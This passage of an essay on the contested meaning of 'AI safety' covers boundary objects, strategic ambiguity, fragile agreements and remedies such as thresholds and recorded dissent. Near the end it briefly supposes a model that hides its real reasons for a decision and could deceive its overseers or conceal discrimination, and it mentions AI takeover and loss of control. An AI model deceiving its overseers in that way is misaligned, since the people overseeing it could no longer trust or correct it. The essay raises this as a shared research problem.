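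Star and Griesemer attribute the cooperation to standard methods as well as boundary objects, but people who defend vague words often leave out the methods. Grinnell wrote exact rules for collecting, preserving and describing specimens. Amateurs had to follow these rules, but they didn't have to share his interest in evolution. The AI equivalent might be a standard incident form for recording what the system did, when, and whom it affected. Alignment and fairness researchers could both use these records without agreeing on the meaning of "safety".

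In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010), Star objected that much of the later work had focused on flexible meanings and neglected the rest of the theory. So calling "safety" a boundary object doesn't show that it is a useful one. In a passage quoted by Moore, Star also noted that administrators and regulators often try to standardise boundary objects. According to King, Star thought that each new standard leaves some things out, and that these then need new boundary objects. If so, giving a loose word a single definition can create the need for another loose word. Once a code fixes its list of systemic risks, people who care about the omitted ones have to find another shared phrase.

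Organisations can be vague on purpose. Eisenberg argued in 1984 that this "strategic ambiguity" lets people with different goals work together and makes change easier. Making Science Public's *Polysemy, safety and epistemic risks in AI discourse* (2026) describes work suggesting that scientists can also benefit from words with several meanings. But Eisenberg also found that ambiguity protects people who are already privileged. A study summarised by the Institute for Public Relations shows how this might happen. Employees who received ambiguous messages adopted the interpretations their managers gave them instead of forming their own.

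Organisational researchers disagree about whether ambiguity is a resource or an "ugly" problem, as Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) report. The answer may depend on who gets to interpret the message. If an AI company tells its staff that safety comes first, a junior engineer may think this includes preventing discrimination, and a manager may soon tell them it doesn't.

### When agreements break

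Stix and Maas acknowledge three weaknesses in incompletely theorized agreements. They can break suddenly, because nobody has worked out where the agreement ends. They are temporary, and an early agreement may cut short a discussion that would have produced a better policy for both sides. If people agree only on vague principles, they get the "worst of both worlds", since they stop discussing their differences and still have no policy.

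Agreement on the AI Act's definition of systemic risk lasted until the Code's drafters had to turn the definition into a list and decide whether to include discrimination. Three decades earlier, Sunstein had pointed out that legislators often agree on a general requirement, something like "a margin of safety", and leave the details to people who were not parties to the agreement.

New evidence could also break an agreement. Alignment and fairness researchers might both support letting outside experts test AI models. If a test showed that wider access made it much easier to steal a dangerous model, alignment researchers might want to restrict access, while fairness researchers might still need it to look for discrimination. Agreeing beforehand on when to reconsider the access rules would have avoided some trouble.

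### On whose terms

Lazar and Nelson argue that the choice of terms decides who is heard, so vague agreement may not be fair even if every group can interpret it in its own way. When governments worried about AI turn to "the field of AI safety", they consult people who already describe their work that way. Those people then help set research priorities, and their mainly technical agenda leaves out much of what Lazar and Nelson think is needed to make AI safe. They want a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it.

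One response would be to broaden the meaning of "AI safety". A US advisory committee recommended this, warning that a narrow view gives an incomplete picture of safe systems, according to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024). Chen, who works at the same institute, would rather people concerned about present harms resist the "broad political banner". Both want to give those harms more weight, but they disagree about whether joining the larger field would help.

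Researchers could test the objection by comparing who gives evidence to an inquiry into "AI safety" with who gives evidence to one into "harm from AI", and whose proposals reach each final report. Inviting more groups would not be enough if the recommendations still came from only one. Researchers could also test Yudkowsky's fear by checking whether work to prevent extinction loses funding when "safety" takes on a broader meaning.

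### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | What it reveals | What it can still hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several definitions side by side | Readers' time, and no answer in a borderline case | Who means what | How many people use each meaning |
| A graded scale | Agreeing on the levels and what they measure | How serious an event was | Differences that don't fit on one scale |
| The threshold in place of the label | Longer sentences and a somewhat arbitrary line | What falls outside the rule | Why the line is where it is |
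| Recorded dissent | Slower drafting and a text with less authority | What the losing side wanted, and why | The views of people nobody consulted |
| Separate words for separate fears | Weaker alliances, and a quarrel over who keeps the old word | That there are different problems to work on | Causes that the problems have in common |

Statutes should mostly state the threshold instead of using a label. If a law says "an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people" wherever it would otherwise say "catastrophe", a fairness researcher can see at once which deaths it excludes. A legislature can record objections in a committee report, where they won't confuse a court about what the law requires.

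Standards need a single definition of each term because companies and testers have to apply it the same way. Graded scales are also useful in standards, since a wiped database and an AI takeover require very different responses. Each scale should measure only one thing, but Apollo Research's three degrees of loss of control combine more than one. An incident form could include separate scores for the harm and for how hard it was to stop.

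Recording dissent would work especially well in standards and voluntary codes. A short note under the list of risks could be enough: "Two earlier drafts included discrimination. The drafters removed it because they thought other laws covered it better. Some of the Act's negotiators disagreed." Drafters might resist adding such a note, presumably partly because it would give companies' critics something to quote.

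Researchers can use several definitions, as NIST's glossary shows, provided that each paper states which one it uses. *“Risk” vs. “Risk” vs. “Risk”* describes software that enforces this by recognising 24 everyday terms, including "risk" and "safety", and making the writer choose among 45 standard senses before using them. Someone still has to write the list of senses, so an argument over what to include would become an argument about the list. A threshold is better for forecasts, because people can check later whether the event happened.

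Separate terms for different risks are most useful to funders and to agencies with limited staff. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Albergotti that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes. A funder who lists extinction and unfair lending as two programmes has to decide openly how much to spend on each. But a new term can favour one side of a dispute. *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"* (2025) proposes replacing "AI safety" with "responsible AI", arguing that the danger lies in how people use the technology. Alignment researchers would object that a system might be dangerous even when people use it responsibly.

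Separate vocabularies could also drive researchers further apart. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour having AI safety and AI ethics researchers work on shared problems, which they call "critical bridging", rather than confront or ignore each other. One such problem might be a model that hides its real reasons for a decision. Alignment researchers would want to know whether it could deceive the people overseeing it, and fairness researchers would want to know whether it could conceal discrimination. Both groups could run the same experiments and publish the results under different headings.
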